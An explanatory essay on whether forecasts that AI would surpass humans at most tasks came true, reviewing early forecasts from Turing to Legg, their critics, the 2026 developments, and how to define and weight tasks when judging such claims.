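# Was it right to forecast that AI would become smarter than humans at most tasks?

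## The forecast and the three questions it raises

The forecast is that machines will one day do most intellectual tasks better than people. Computer scientists, mathematicians and science-fiction writers have made it in various forms for decades, and for most of that time few of their colleagues took it seriously. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the journalist George Musser quotes Ben Goertzel, a researcher who held on to the idea through the 1990s, as saying that "people thought you were a nutcase" if you even talked about building thinking machines then. Deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on large amounts of data, took off around 2012 and is the basis of nearly all of today's prominent AI systems. Forecasts from before that year (the early forecasts) are the hardest to judge and probably the most interesting, because the people who made them had so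 little working technology to go on.

People who talk about the forecast coming true often mean different things by it. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its model GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said he would eat his hat if testers failed to find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" and Astra cannot. Both remarks, reported in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), could be true. Walsh was talking about matching all human cognitive abilities, and a machine could outdo people at most paid work but still fail at something a child finds easy. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Huang named no definition or test, so it is harder to tell what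 he meant.

### AGI, superintelligence and narrow programs

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. People who need a more precise definition choose their own. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, sets the threshold in *My AI Opinions* (2026) at AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. An AI that could do nearly every desk job but could not repair a boiler might meet Alexander's definition but not OpenAI's, because a lot of economically valuable work is manual.

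Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The forecast is a stronger claim than AGI, because machines must beat people and not just match them, but a weaker one than superintelligence, because they may win narrowly and only at most tasks. The early AGI researchers expected machines to pass straight through the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point". Some people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence.

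How good an AI is at a task is separate from how many kinds of task it can attempt. Musser gives the example of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic but can do almost nothing else. The first large language models (programs that learn to write and answer questions by learning to predict the next word of a text) could attempt any task, but their writing was barely coherent.

The forecast refers to "machines" in the plural, so a collection of narrow programs could fulfil it. If engineers built ten thousand programs, each better than people at one task, the forecast would literally have come true, even though no single machine could learn another task. Something like this has already happened in the forecasting of world events. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI now equals or beats the best humans on conventional forecasting questions, but that the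 systems that do so are mostly specialised ones from startups, with general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. The choice between narrow and general systems changes the date by only half a year there, but in other cases it could decide the answer. When OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, it credited the proof to an internal model stronger than Astra. The AGI Society sensibly concluded that abilities spread over several systems do not all belong to one of them.

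### Direction, date and route

Someone in 1900 might have forecast that people would achieve powered flight by 1910, in a machine with flapping wings. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903, with fixed wings and propellers. The forecast would have been right about the direction (people would fly) and the date (by 1910), but wrong about the route (flapping wings). Another forecaster who expected propeller aeroplanes, but not until the 1950s, would have been right about the direction and route but badly wrong about the date.

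The AI forecast can be divided the same way. The direction is the claim that machines will surpass humans at most intellectual tasks, the date is when this will happen, and the route is the technical method that will get them there. A forecaster might have expected programmers to write out the rules of reasoning by hand, or to copy a human brain in software, rather than to train networks on data.

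The forecast's direction, date and route are not equally easy to get wrong. A forecast of direction without a date can never fail, because the forecaster can always ask for more time. Adding a date makes failure possible, though "by 2100" is much safer than "by 2030" and deserves less credit if the event comes in 2029. A mistake about the route doesn't necessarily undermine the rest of the forecast. Birds were good evidence that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and remained so after flapping wings turned out to be a dead end. People who believe in the direction of the AI forecast often reason similarly from the brain, a physical object that already does every intellectual task humans can do. Many sceptics accept that much. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, holds that responsible sceptics don't assume human abilities rest on mechanisms no machine could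 reproduce.

Williams similarly separates the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale. He thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that AI will improve more slowly, more unevenly and with less effect than enthusiasts expect, not that the direction is wrong. Scale includes how far AI will surpass humans. Forecasting superintelligence is therefore a bigger claim about scale than forecasting that AI will become slightly better than humans at most tasks, and people who made only the smaller claim should not be judged on whether superintelligence arrives.

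Careful forecasters usually make probability forecasts, which attach a chance to an event, rather than name a single year. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives AGI, on his 90% definition, a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His median forecast is 2034, the date by which he thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. It would be a mistake to call him wrong if 2027 passes without AGI, because he gave that outcome a 75% chance. He also gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive after 2045 or never.

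In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class, such as Navier–Stokes, was about 2054. The median is the middle answer, so it doesn't show how far apart the answers were. One researcher could have answered 2030 and another 2090.

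The median is also easy to confuse with the mode, the single most likely year. The best-known case is *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group including Alexander published in April 2025. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) quotes the group as saying that 2027 was their "modal (most likely) year" and that their medians were "somewhat longer". These statements are consistent. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 12% chance of happening in 2027, 10% in 2028, 8% in each of the next two years, 6% in each of the two after that, and less in every later year. The mode is 2027, even though the forecaster thinks there is an 88% chance that the event will *not* happen that year. The median is 2032, when the running total reaches 50%.

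### What AI can do and what people use it for

Most evidence about what AI can do comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring method that lets researchers compare systems. One benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, puts an AI in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, so it has to work out the goal itself. ARC Prize, which runs the test, gave Astra 62.7% with its standard software and 99.9% with software that let the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next. The model and the tasks were the same both times, so scores should be reported with the set-up used. ARC Prize also warned against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI. The test covers only the ability to learn something new quickly, while the forecast is about most kinds of ability.

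People use AI for far fewer tasks than it could in theory speed up. In March 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compared the two. Its researchers took a list of the tasks that make up about 800 American occupations, along with earlier ratings of whether a language model could at least double the speed of each task. They then checked which tasks appeared often enough to count in people's work with Claude, giving full weight to tasks that Claude did automatically and half weight to those where it helped a person. In computer and mathematical occupations, raters judged that a language model could at least double the speed of 94% of tasks, but Claude covered 33%. Raters also thought a language model could speed up authorising drug refills for pharmacies, which Anthropic had never seen Claude do. The company's explanations for such gaps include legal constraints, the need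 for special software, the time it takes people to check results, and the limitations of the models themselves.

Neither percentage shows whether AI is better than people. Doubling a worker's speed is easier than outperforming the worker. The ratings also date from early 2023, when models were far weaker, and the usage figures cover only one company's product.

Surveys of workers and firms, though, suggest that most use of AI is still light. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) asked American workers which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they regularly did, and which of those they had used AI for. It calls AI use "widespread but shallow" because workers use AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half do. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries.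 Although 69% of the firms used AI, the executives themselves averaged only an hour and a half a week with it, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by the US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), reports that models are improving steadily while firms mostly use them lightly or not at all.

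Limited use of AI at work is perhaps some evidence against the forecast. Employers save money by replacing expensive work with cheap work, so if they decline to do it for years, one possible explanation is that the AI is worse at the job than its test scores suggest. But Bick and colleagues found large differences in use between workers doing very similar jobs, which the software's abilities can hardly explain. They also found less use in clerical work than the exposure ratings would predict, and suggest that privacy rules and modest technical skills may be holding it back. Heavy use would not settle the question either, since nearly everyone uses a spell-checker without thinking it writes better than they do.

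The forecast itself is about what AI can do. Someone who also predicted mass unemployment or an economic boom was forecasting how AI would be used, and could be wrong about that but right about AI's capability.

### Why the argument revived in 2026

The argument resumed in 2026 because AI began doing things that many experts had thought were decades away. The Navier–Stokes solution came in September, a few days after Astra's release and the accompanying talk of an "AGI era". In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The same month METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025. Writers who had followed the subject for years began reviewing what people had said about it. Dylan Matthews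 wrote in *The AI people have been right a lot* that he had been wrong in 2015 to dismiss the people who took AI seriously, and Todd scored 18 months of forecasts against events. Alexander challenged Pinker, a long-standing sceptic about AI doom, to a public debate, but they exchanged open letters instead, beginning with Pinker's *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) and Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026).

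### What a fair judge has to do

The order of the steps matters, mainly because a judge who already knows the result can bend the earlier ones to fit it.

1. Find the forecaster's original words and their date. The search has to take in forecasts that failed as well as the famous ones, or it will turn up only people who look prescient.
2. Break the forecast into separate claims and sort them into direction, date and route. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, shows why this is worth the trouble. In a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026, Nardo finds that the technical claims held up and the political and cultural ones mostly did not. A single grade would hide that.
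3. Fix the meaning of "smarter at most tasks" before looking at any scores. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, put the difficulty to Information Age as "Which humans? Smarter at what?" The judge also has to say whether many narrow programs count, or only one general system.
4. Compare AI with those people on those tasks, using the newest systems available. A result from early 2026 describes models that their makers have since replaced.
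5. Measure how fast AI is improving. Some forecasts are still open, meaning that the event has not happened and the deadline has not passed, and the pace of improvement is a large part of the evidence on those.
6. Score the dates and probabilities by a rule that the judge picked beforehand, and apply the same rule to the doubters.
7. Only then decide who deserves credit, which depends on the forecaster's reasons as well as the result. Someone who predicted powered flight by 1910 because of a dream also got the date right.

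## Finding out what early forecasters said

Many of the best-known forecasts about AI circulate in versions that differ from the originals, sometimes enough to change whether the forecast failed. Anyone judging a forecast therefore has to go back to the original text and note when the forecast was made, what exactly the forecaster expected to happen, the deadline, the probability, and any conditions.

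In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed an imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes of questions. The deadline is therefore about 2000, and the event is unusually exact, since the machine has to fool the interrogator at least three times in ten. The 70% is part of the event and not Turing's confidence that it would happen, which he expressed only as "I believe". He also expected that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted", which is a forecast about people's language and opinions.

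Neither statement means that machines would match people at most intellectual tasks by 2000. In a BBC radio discussion in 1952, the mathematician Max Newman suggested that it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance in a test with no questions barred. Turing agreed and said it would take at least 100 years. According to Jack Copeland's introduction to the 1950 paper, Turing's friend Robin Gandy thought Turing meant it partly as "propaganda". Wanting to change minds may have led Turing to pick a bold date, but the test he picked to go with it was easy.

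### Simon, Good and Minsky

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, were bolder. On 14 November 1957 Simon gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh that the two had prepared together. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958) made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or "qualitative statements".

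That wording of the fourth prediction comes from the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), which omit the end of the sentence. Without the ending, the prediction looks almost empty, because psychologists already wrote plenty of theories as qualitative statements. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a magazine article from the time, includes the ending, which specifies that the statements would be about the properties of computer programs. Simon told Burck that he stood by all four predictions, three years before they were due.

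The speech also made a much larger claim, that the range of problems machines could handle would become "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". Simon and Newell gave no deadline for this except "in a visible future". Their 1967 deadline was for the chess prediction, so they did not forecast human-level AI by that year.

Simon's other famous line is that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". It comes from a 1960 essay that he reprinted in a 1965 book, so the deadline was 1980. RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) dates the line to 1965, and The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) dates it to 1956, which would wrongly put the deadline at 1985 or 1976.

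Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced this and many other forecasts to their sources. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to list work in which people would keep their greatest comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on meeting face to face. The list probably doesn't weaken the technical claim much, because comparative advantage concerns what each party does *relatively* best, and people would still have one if machines were better at everything. The list mainly shows that Simon was not forecasting the end of jobs.

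The statistician I. J. Good went further and forecast superintelligence. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. This is one of the few early forecasts with a clear definition, a deadline and a rough probability (over 50%). Good expected the machine to be a very large artificial neural network that would learn partly from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does, and would be very good at ordinary language. He thought miniature radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons.

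Good also published other dates, which Muehlhauser collected. In 1959 he guessed 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 1972 to 1989, assuming it happened within a century, which he thought only more likely than not. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1970 he guessed about 1994, give or take ten years. Good looks worse if judged by the 1962 guess alone than by the 1970 guess alone, so a fair judge has to use all his guesses or choose one by a rule that doesn't depend on how it makes him look.

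Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said in 1961 that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016, but the word "may" makes the forecast almost impossible to score. In 1964 Burck reported a firmer prediction from Minsky, that in thirty years computers would "in many ways" be smarter than people, though only after very smart people had worked very long hours. In 1967 Minsky wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" and that few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline was between 1992 and 1997, which fits what he told Burck.

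The quotation usually used to represent Minsky's view is much more extreme. In *Life* magazine in 1970, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in "from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it as soon as the article appeared, and later called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, complained of imaginary quotations and of demonstrations that never took place. Muehlhauser points out that Darrach also made errors anyone can check, such as misspelling the name of Shakey, the robot the article was about, and calling Alan Turing "Ronald". None of this proves that the quotation was invented, and Muehlhauser found no source before 1981 for the cautious view that Minsky later remembered holding, that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to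 four hundred years. But the 1967 passage is undisputed and in Minsky's own words, so anyone judging his forecasts can leave the magazine quotation out.

### Dates worked out from computer hardware

By the late 1980s, some forecasters were estimating the brain's computing power and extending the trend in computer hardware to find the year when computers would match it. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years. In a 1998 article, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he expected cheap machines to match the brain's computing power in the 2020s. The second forecast is about hardware, but Moravec also argued that AI performance tends to improve as fast as the machines available to researchers.

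In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second, assuming 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, and about 100 five-bit signals a second at each synapse. Moravec's estimate was a thousand times lower, 10¹⁴, which he reached by working out how much computing it takes to do the retina's job and scaling up to the whole brain. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 managed 1.5 × 10¹², about six doublings short of Moravec's figure and about sixteen short of the higher one. Assuming that speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, Bostrom calculated that supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. He also offered "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would need about fifteen years to learn enough about the brain's basic principles for programmers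 to copy them.

Bostrom's abstract offered "the case for believing" that superhuman AI would arrive in the first third of the 21st century. This reads like a forecast for 2033, but in a 2008 postscript he said that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, and that he gave superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by then. He wrote the postscript ten years after the paper, which is reason for a little suspicion, but the deadline was still 25 years off, so he wasn't explaining away a failed forecast.

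The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge relied largely on the same hardware trend. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that greater-than-human intelligence would be created within thirty years. Knowing that the writer Charles Platt had complained that AI enthusiasts had been saying this for the last thirty years, Vinge added fixed dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of AI predictions, counts the forecast as wrong because thirty years ran out in 2023. But Vinge gave the range so that nobody would have to interpret "thirty years", and it has four years left.

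Vinge's forecast also covered more than AI. He thought superhuman intelligence might come from computers, from large networks that "wake up", from people working very closely with machines, or from biological improvement of the human brain. A genetically enhanced genius would have fulfilled his forecast, but not a forecast about AI alone. Unusually, he also said that if he was wrong, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because designers could not automate their increasingly complex work.

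The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the forecaster most closely associated with a single year. The publisher of one of his later books says he first predicted that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). People sometimes confuse this date with 2045, when he expects the "Singularity", a far larger transformation.

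The forecasts of Moravec, Vinge, Bostrom and Kurzweil seem to agree fairly well, but they were not made independently. All four were based on the growth of computing power, and Vinge and Bostrom both cited Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who co-founded the Singularity Institute, thought instead that good algorithms mattered much more than computing power. He estimated that an ordinary desktop computer of 2008 could probably run a mind about as smart as a human's. In the early 2000s the institute published a best guess that its own AI would pass human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, depending heavily on funding. By 2008, when he began a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had dropped such dates. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of the debate's 700-page record, quotes him as saying "I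 don't know which decade and you don't know either". Both men thought machine intelligence would probably arrive this century, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Yudkowsky expected one AI to improve itself far beyond everything else in "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", while Hanson expected growth to spread across the whole economy. Hanson also thought it slightly more likely that computer copies of human brains would come first, while Yudkowsky expected AI that people had designed.

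In a 2011 interview, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe. He had been publishing similar estimates on his blog since 2009.

| Forecaster and year | Event | Date | Stated confidence | Route or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Computer fools an average interrogator at least 30% of the time in five minutes | About 2000 | "I believe" | Storage of about 10⁹ |
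| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Chess champion, new theorem, admired music, psychology as programs | 1967 | None given | Unless the rules bar computers from chess |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Machines handle the whole range of human problems | "Visible future" | None given | Programs that use rules of thumb |
| Simon, 1960 (reprinted 1965) | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | None given | Technical ability only |
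| Good, 1965 | Machine far surpasses the cleverest person at everything intellectual | 2000 | Over 50% | Very large neural network |
| Minsky, 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | Within a generation | "I am convinced" | None given |
| Minsky, 1970 (disputed) | Average human general intelligence | 1973–1978 | Minsky denied saying it | None given |
| Moravec, 1988 | Robots with human intelligence are common | 2038 | "I believe" | Growth in computing power |
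| Moravec, 1998 | Cheap hardware matches the brain | 2020s | None given | Trend continues |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | "Surprised" if outside the range | AI, networks, human–machine teams or biology |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superintelligence | 2033 | Under 50% (added in 2008) | Imitating the brain's principles |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005 | Human-level intelligence | 2029 | None given | Growth in computing power |
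| Yudkowsky's institute, early 2000s | Its own AI passes human level | 2005–2020 | "Best guess" | Depends on funding |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | One AI rapidly outgrows everything else | No decade given | "Likely" | Better algorithms |
| Legg, 2011 | Human-level intelligence | 2018, 2028, 2050 | 10%, 50%, 90% | No global catastrophe |

### What the doubters said

The most substantial early critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation in 1965 and expanded it into the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He saw that programmers working on game playing, translation, problem solving and pattern recognition had quick success with simple cases, and then progress slowed or stopped.

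Dreyfus argued that people don't play chess, understand language or solve problems by following explicit rules. A good chess player notices that one part of the board looks promising before counting out any moves. A listener works out what an ambiguous word means from the situation, without going through every possible meaning. Someone solving a problem sees what is essential and ignores the rest. The programs of the time had to search through the possibilities one by one or rely on rules of thumb that a programmer had written down, and the number of possibilities increases very quickly as a problem grows. Dreyfus therefore thought that early success on a small problem was very poor evidence that the same methods would work on a large one.

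Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer". Muehlhauser went back to the report and found other passages in which Dreyfus made clear that he meant a computer running the hand-written symbolic programs of the day. On that reading, Dreyfus was criticizing one approach to AI and left open whether machines could succeed by another. Muehlhauser had expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but came to think the critique was largely correct and "for roughly the right reasons". He concedes that he can't know how it would have struck him without fifty years' hindsight. He also found that AI researchers hardly answered Dreyfus at the time, and often misrepresented him when they did.

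Misreading has hurt Dreyfus's reputation, as it has Simon's. His remark that "no chess program can play even amateur chess" was about the programs of 1965, and it was roughly true. Burck had reported a year earlier that no chess program played much better than an advanced novice. Yet RealClearBooks mentions the remark while discussing arguments against AI that later collapsed.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had similar doubts and was better placed to persuade engineers. In 1961 he pointed out that computers did one small operation at a time through precise wiring, while the brain had a large share of its neurons active at once, connected in ways that looked rather random. He thought that recognising patterns or translating languages efficiently might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, describable job. Two years later he said the problem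 of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever came. At the same 1961 discussion, Minsky bet that an IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, could read print faster than a human if someone programmed it properly. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?", which anyone judging a forecast should also ask.

Other objections are less relevant to the forecast, which was about how well machines would do tasks. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. A machine that felt nothing would fail this test even if it wrote better sonnets than people. The psychologist Ulric Neisser told Burck that human thought develops as a person grows, is closely tied to emotion and serves many motives at once. This objection is more relevant,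 because Neisser thought a machine without those qualities would make worse social and moral decisions, which are intellectual tasks too.

The librarian Mortimer Taube argued in 1961 that machines could not equal the human mind, citing Gödel's theorem, a result in logic about statements that a formal system can neither prove nor disprove. Turing had already replied to this kind of argument that nobody had shown the human mind to be free of such limits. Arthur Samuel of IBM held that "man himself must be smarter than the machine" to instruct it. Yet Samuel had written a draughts program that regularly beat him, even if its reliance on speed, accuracy and memory, and on methods he had taught it, may be a good reason not to call it clever.

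### Memory and misquotation

People on both sides of the debate have made errors in the record, including people who were there. In a reminiscence on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, one writer remembers laughing at the ten-year chess prediction during an inaugural address in 1956, but the speech was the 1957 banquet address.

Rodney Brooks, a robotics researcher at MIT, made a worse mistake and later corrected it himself. His 1988 column, *AI: great expectations*, said that a distinguished Stanford professor had predicted in 1962 that computer programming would be obsolete by 1963, because users would talk to neural networks in English. When Brooks republished the column 37 years later, he went back to the original, by Bernard Widrow. Widrow had planned to build a machine with 1,500 adjustable connections in the following year. He had also described, without giving a date,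 a future computer that people would teach by example "with the language of men, not with machine language". Brooks had combined the two claims, and he admitted overstating what Widrow said. He still thinks Widrow's claims were overblown, since it took decades and more than a billion times as many connections before people could do anything like that.

Quotations also leave out the conditions attached to a forecast. Good wrote that nobody would have to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The organism.earth page *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends the sentence before that condition, so readers don't see the warning. Good is partly to blame, because he left the condition out himself when he repeated the claim in his conclusions.

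### What collections of old forecasts show

Collecting as many forecasts as possible is the usual way to avoid arguing from a few famous quotations. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala did this in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), partly to test the old joke that AI is always 20 years away. Of their 257 predictions about AI, 95 included a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the forecast. The forecasts cluster in that range, but most fall outside it, so "always" is wrong. Armstrong and Sotala also checked whether forecasters tended to expect AI just within their own lifetimes, and found no such tendency.

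They also found, more damagingly, that experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and that current forecasts looked much like the ones that had already failed. If people in 1965 and 2010 both say "about 20 years", they are probably not basing the number on the state of the technology. This is a good reason to distrust the dates, but it has little bearing on whether AI would eventually become smarter than humans at most tasks.

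The collection also has problems. Muehlhauser examined a later version with 65 individual forecasts and sorted them by forecaster. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from futurists who had mostly met on a few mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Those three groups make up 46 of the 65. (Muehlhauser counts another 29 as "other", which is probably a slip for 19.) The futurists read and argued with one another, and Kruel's interviewees, including Legg, all answered at about the same time. The contractors who built the collection worked with Yudkowsky's institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and tended to find forecasts that were easy to find from there. Muehlhauser thinks a search that began among machine-learning researchers might have found quite different ones.

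The collection has a gap in the middle, with only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two of them by Moravec. Muehlhauser's reading of the histories suggests that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as something they might see soon, partly because the earlier optimism had embarrassed the field. Even the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", narrow programs that imitated a specialist's decisions. So the joke that AI is always 20 years away doesn't fit these two decades, when hardly anyone was making that forecast.

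People who expected slow progress also had less reason to publish a date, and journalists had less reason to repeat it. Most early AI papers contain no forecast. The best corrective to this bias is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The median answer was therefore between 1992 and 2022, later than Simon, Good or Minsky had suggested in the 1960s. Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on the question until 2005, so the record for the 33 years in between consists almost entirely of predictions that people chose to make.

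## Deciding what "smarter than humans at most tasks" means

The 67 computer scientists who answered the 1972 survey estimated when machines would reach intelligence at the adult human level, a phrase that doesn't specify which adult or which abilities. One may have pictured a machine that could teach physics and another a machine that could run a household, but both estimates would have gone into the same median.

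Before anyone can check whether AI is "smarter than humans at most tasks," they have to choose a list of tasks, decide how much each task counts, pick the people to compare AI with, and set limits on time and cost. People who make these choices differently may disagree about whether the forecast came true, even if they agree about everything AI can do.

### Choosing and weighting the tasks

Suppose desk tasks make up 40% of all the tasks people do, and an AI beats people at 90% of desk tasks but only 10% of the rest. Its wins at desk tasks come to 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of all tasks, and its other wins to 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%, so it wins at 42% and the forecast fails. If the forecaster meant only desk tasks, the same AI wins at 90% and the forecast succeeds. With these win rates, the AI wins at more than half of the tasks counted only if more than half of them are desk tasks, so the result depends on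 which tasks are counted, and further testing of the AI can't settle that.

Counting tasks is the simplest method, but the count depends on how finely someone divides the work. "Answering customers' emails" could be one task or fifty. Weighting tasks by the hours people spend on them avoids this problem, because splitting a task doesn't change how long it takes. If a job has nine tasks that take an hour a week each and a tenth that takes 31 hours, an AI that does the nine short tasks better than humans is ahead on 90% of the job by count, but 22.5% by hours.

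Weighting tasks by economic value, measured in wages, gives yet another answer. If desk tasks in the first example earned 60% of all wages, the AI's share would rise from 42% to 58%, and the forecast would succeed even though the AI hadn't changed. But when machines learn to do a task cheaply, people usually get paid less for it. The task then counts for less in a total that uses current wages, so an AI's score could fall because the AI had improved. A judge who weights by wages or hours should probably take them from a year before AI had much effect on either. Both weights also depend on which work the list includes, and wages leave out all unpaid work, such as bringing up one's own children.

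Whether physical tasks count depends on the forecast. Simon wrote about "any work a man can do", which includes digging ditches, while Good wrote only about intellectual activities. Many jobs mix the two. A mechanic, for example, listens to an engine, works out what is wrong and then replaces the part. Someone judging a forecast about intellectual tasks would have to split that job and give the AI credit for the diagnosis even if it can't replace the part.

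### Choosing the people, the time and the cost

The typical adult is a sensible comparison for everyday abilities such as following a story, but a very low standard for specialist work. Most people can't translate Hungarian at all, so an AI that translates it badly is still better at it than most people. For work that takes training, the median professional is a more informative comparison. The highest standard is the best person in the world, which Good chose when he wrote "any man however clever".

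Comparing AI with professionals means comparing it with a translator at translation, a radiologist at reading scans and a tax lawyer at tax law. No single person could outperform the specialists at most of these tasks. One could reasonably say that an AI slightly worse than the specialist at every task is still smarter than any individual person. Most forecasters didn't say whether they were comparing AI with a single person or with a different specialist for each task.

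Time and money matter because an AI can often do better by working longer or making many attempts. If an AI writes a better legal brief than a lawyer but the computing costs ten times the lawyer's fee, then AI can do the task better, but no client would hire it. That result could count as a success for a forecast about ability alone, but not for one about replacing workers.

### What the main definitions would count as success

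Researchers have tried to settle these choices by defining intelligence or AGI, but they have not agreed on a definition. Shane Legg, who in 2011 gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2028, collected some 70 expert definitions of intelligence with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Brock (2026) notes in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that no two quite agreed.

Legg and Hutter then proposed a formula of their own, in 2007. The intelligence of a system π is

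Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ.

An environment here is anything a computer program could simulate that gives the system observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. V is the total reward the system can expect to collect there, capped at 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so it measures how complicated the environment is. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that needs a 20-bit program counts 1/1,024 as much as one that needs a 10-bit program.

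The formula needs no list of jobs, because it covers every possible task, but it weights those tasks strangely. A program that simulated a working hospital would be enormously long, so running a hospital well would add practically nothing to the total, while simple puzzles would add a lot. A machine could therefore outscore people without being able to do any human job. Nobody can calculate the exact score, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. The formula is useful for thinking about what "general" could mean, but it can't be used to tell whether the forecast has come true.

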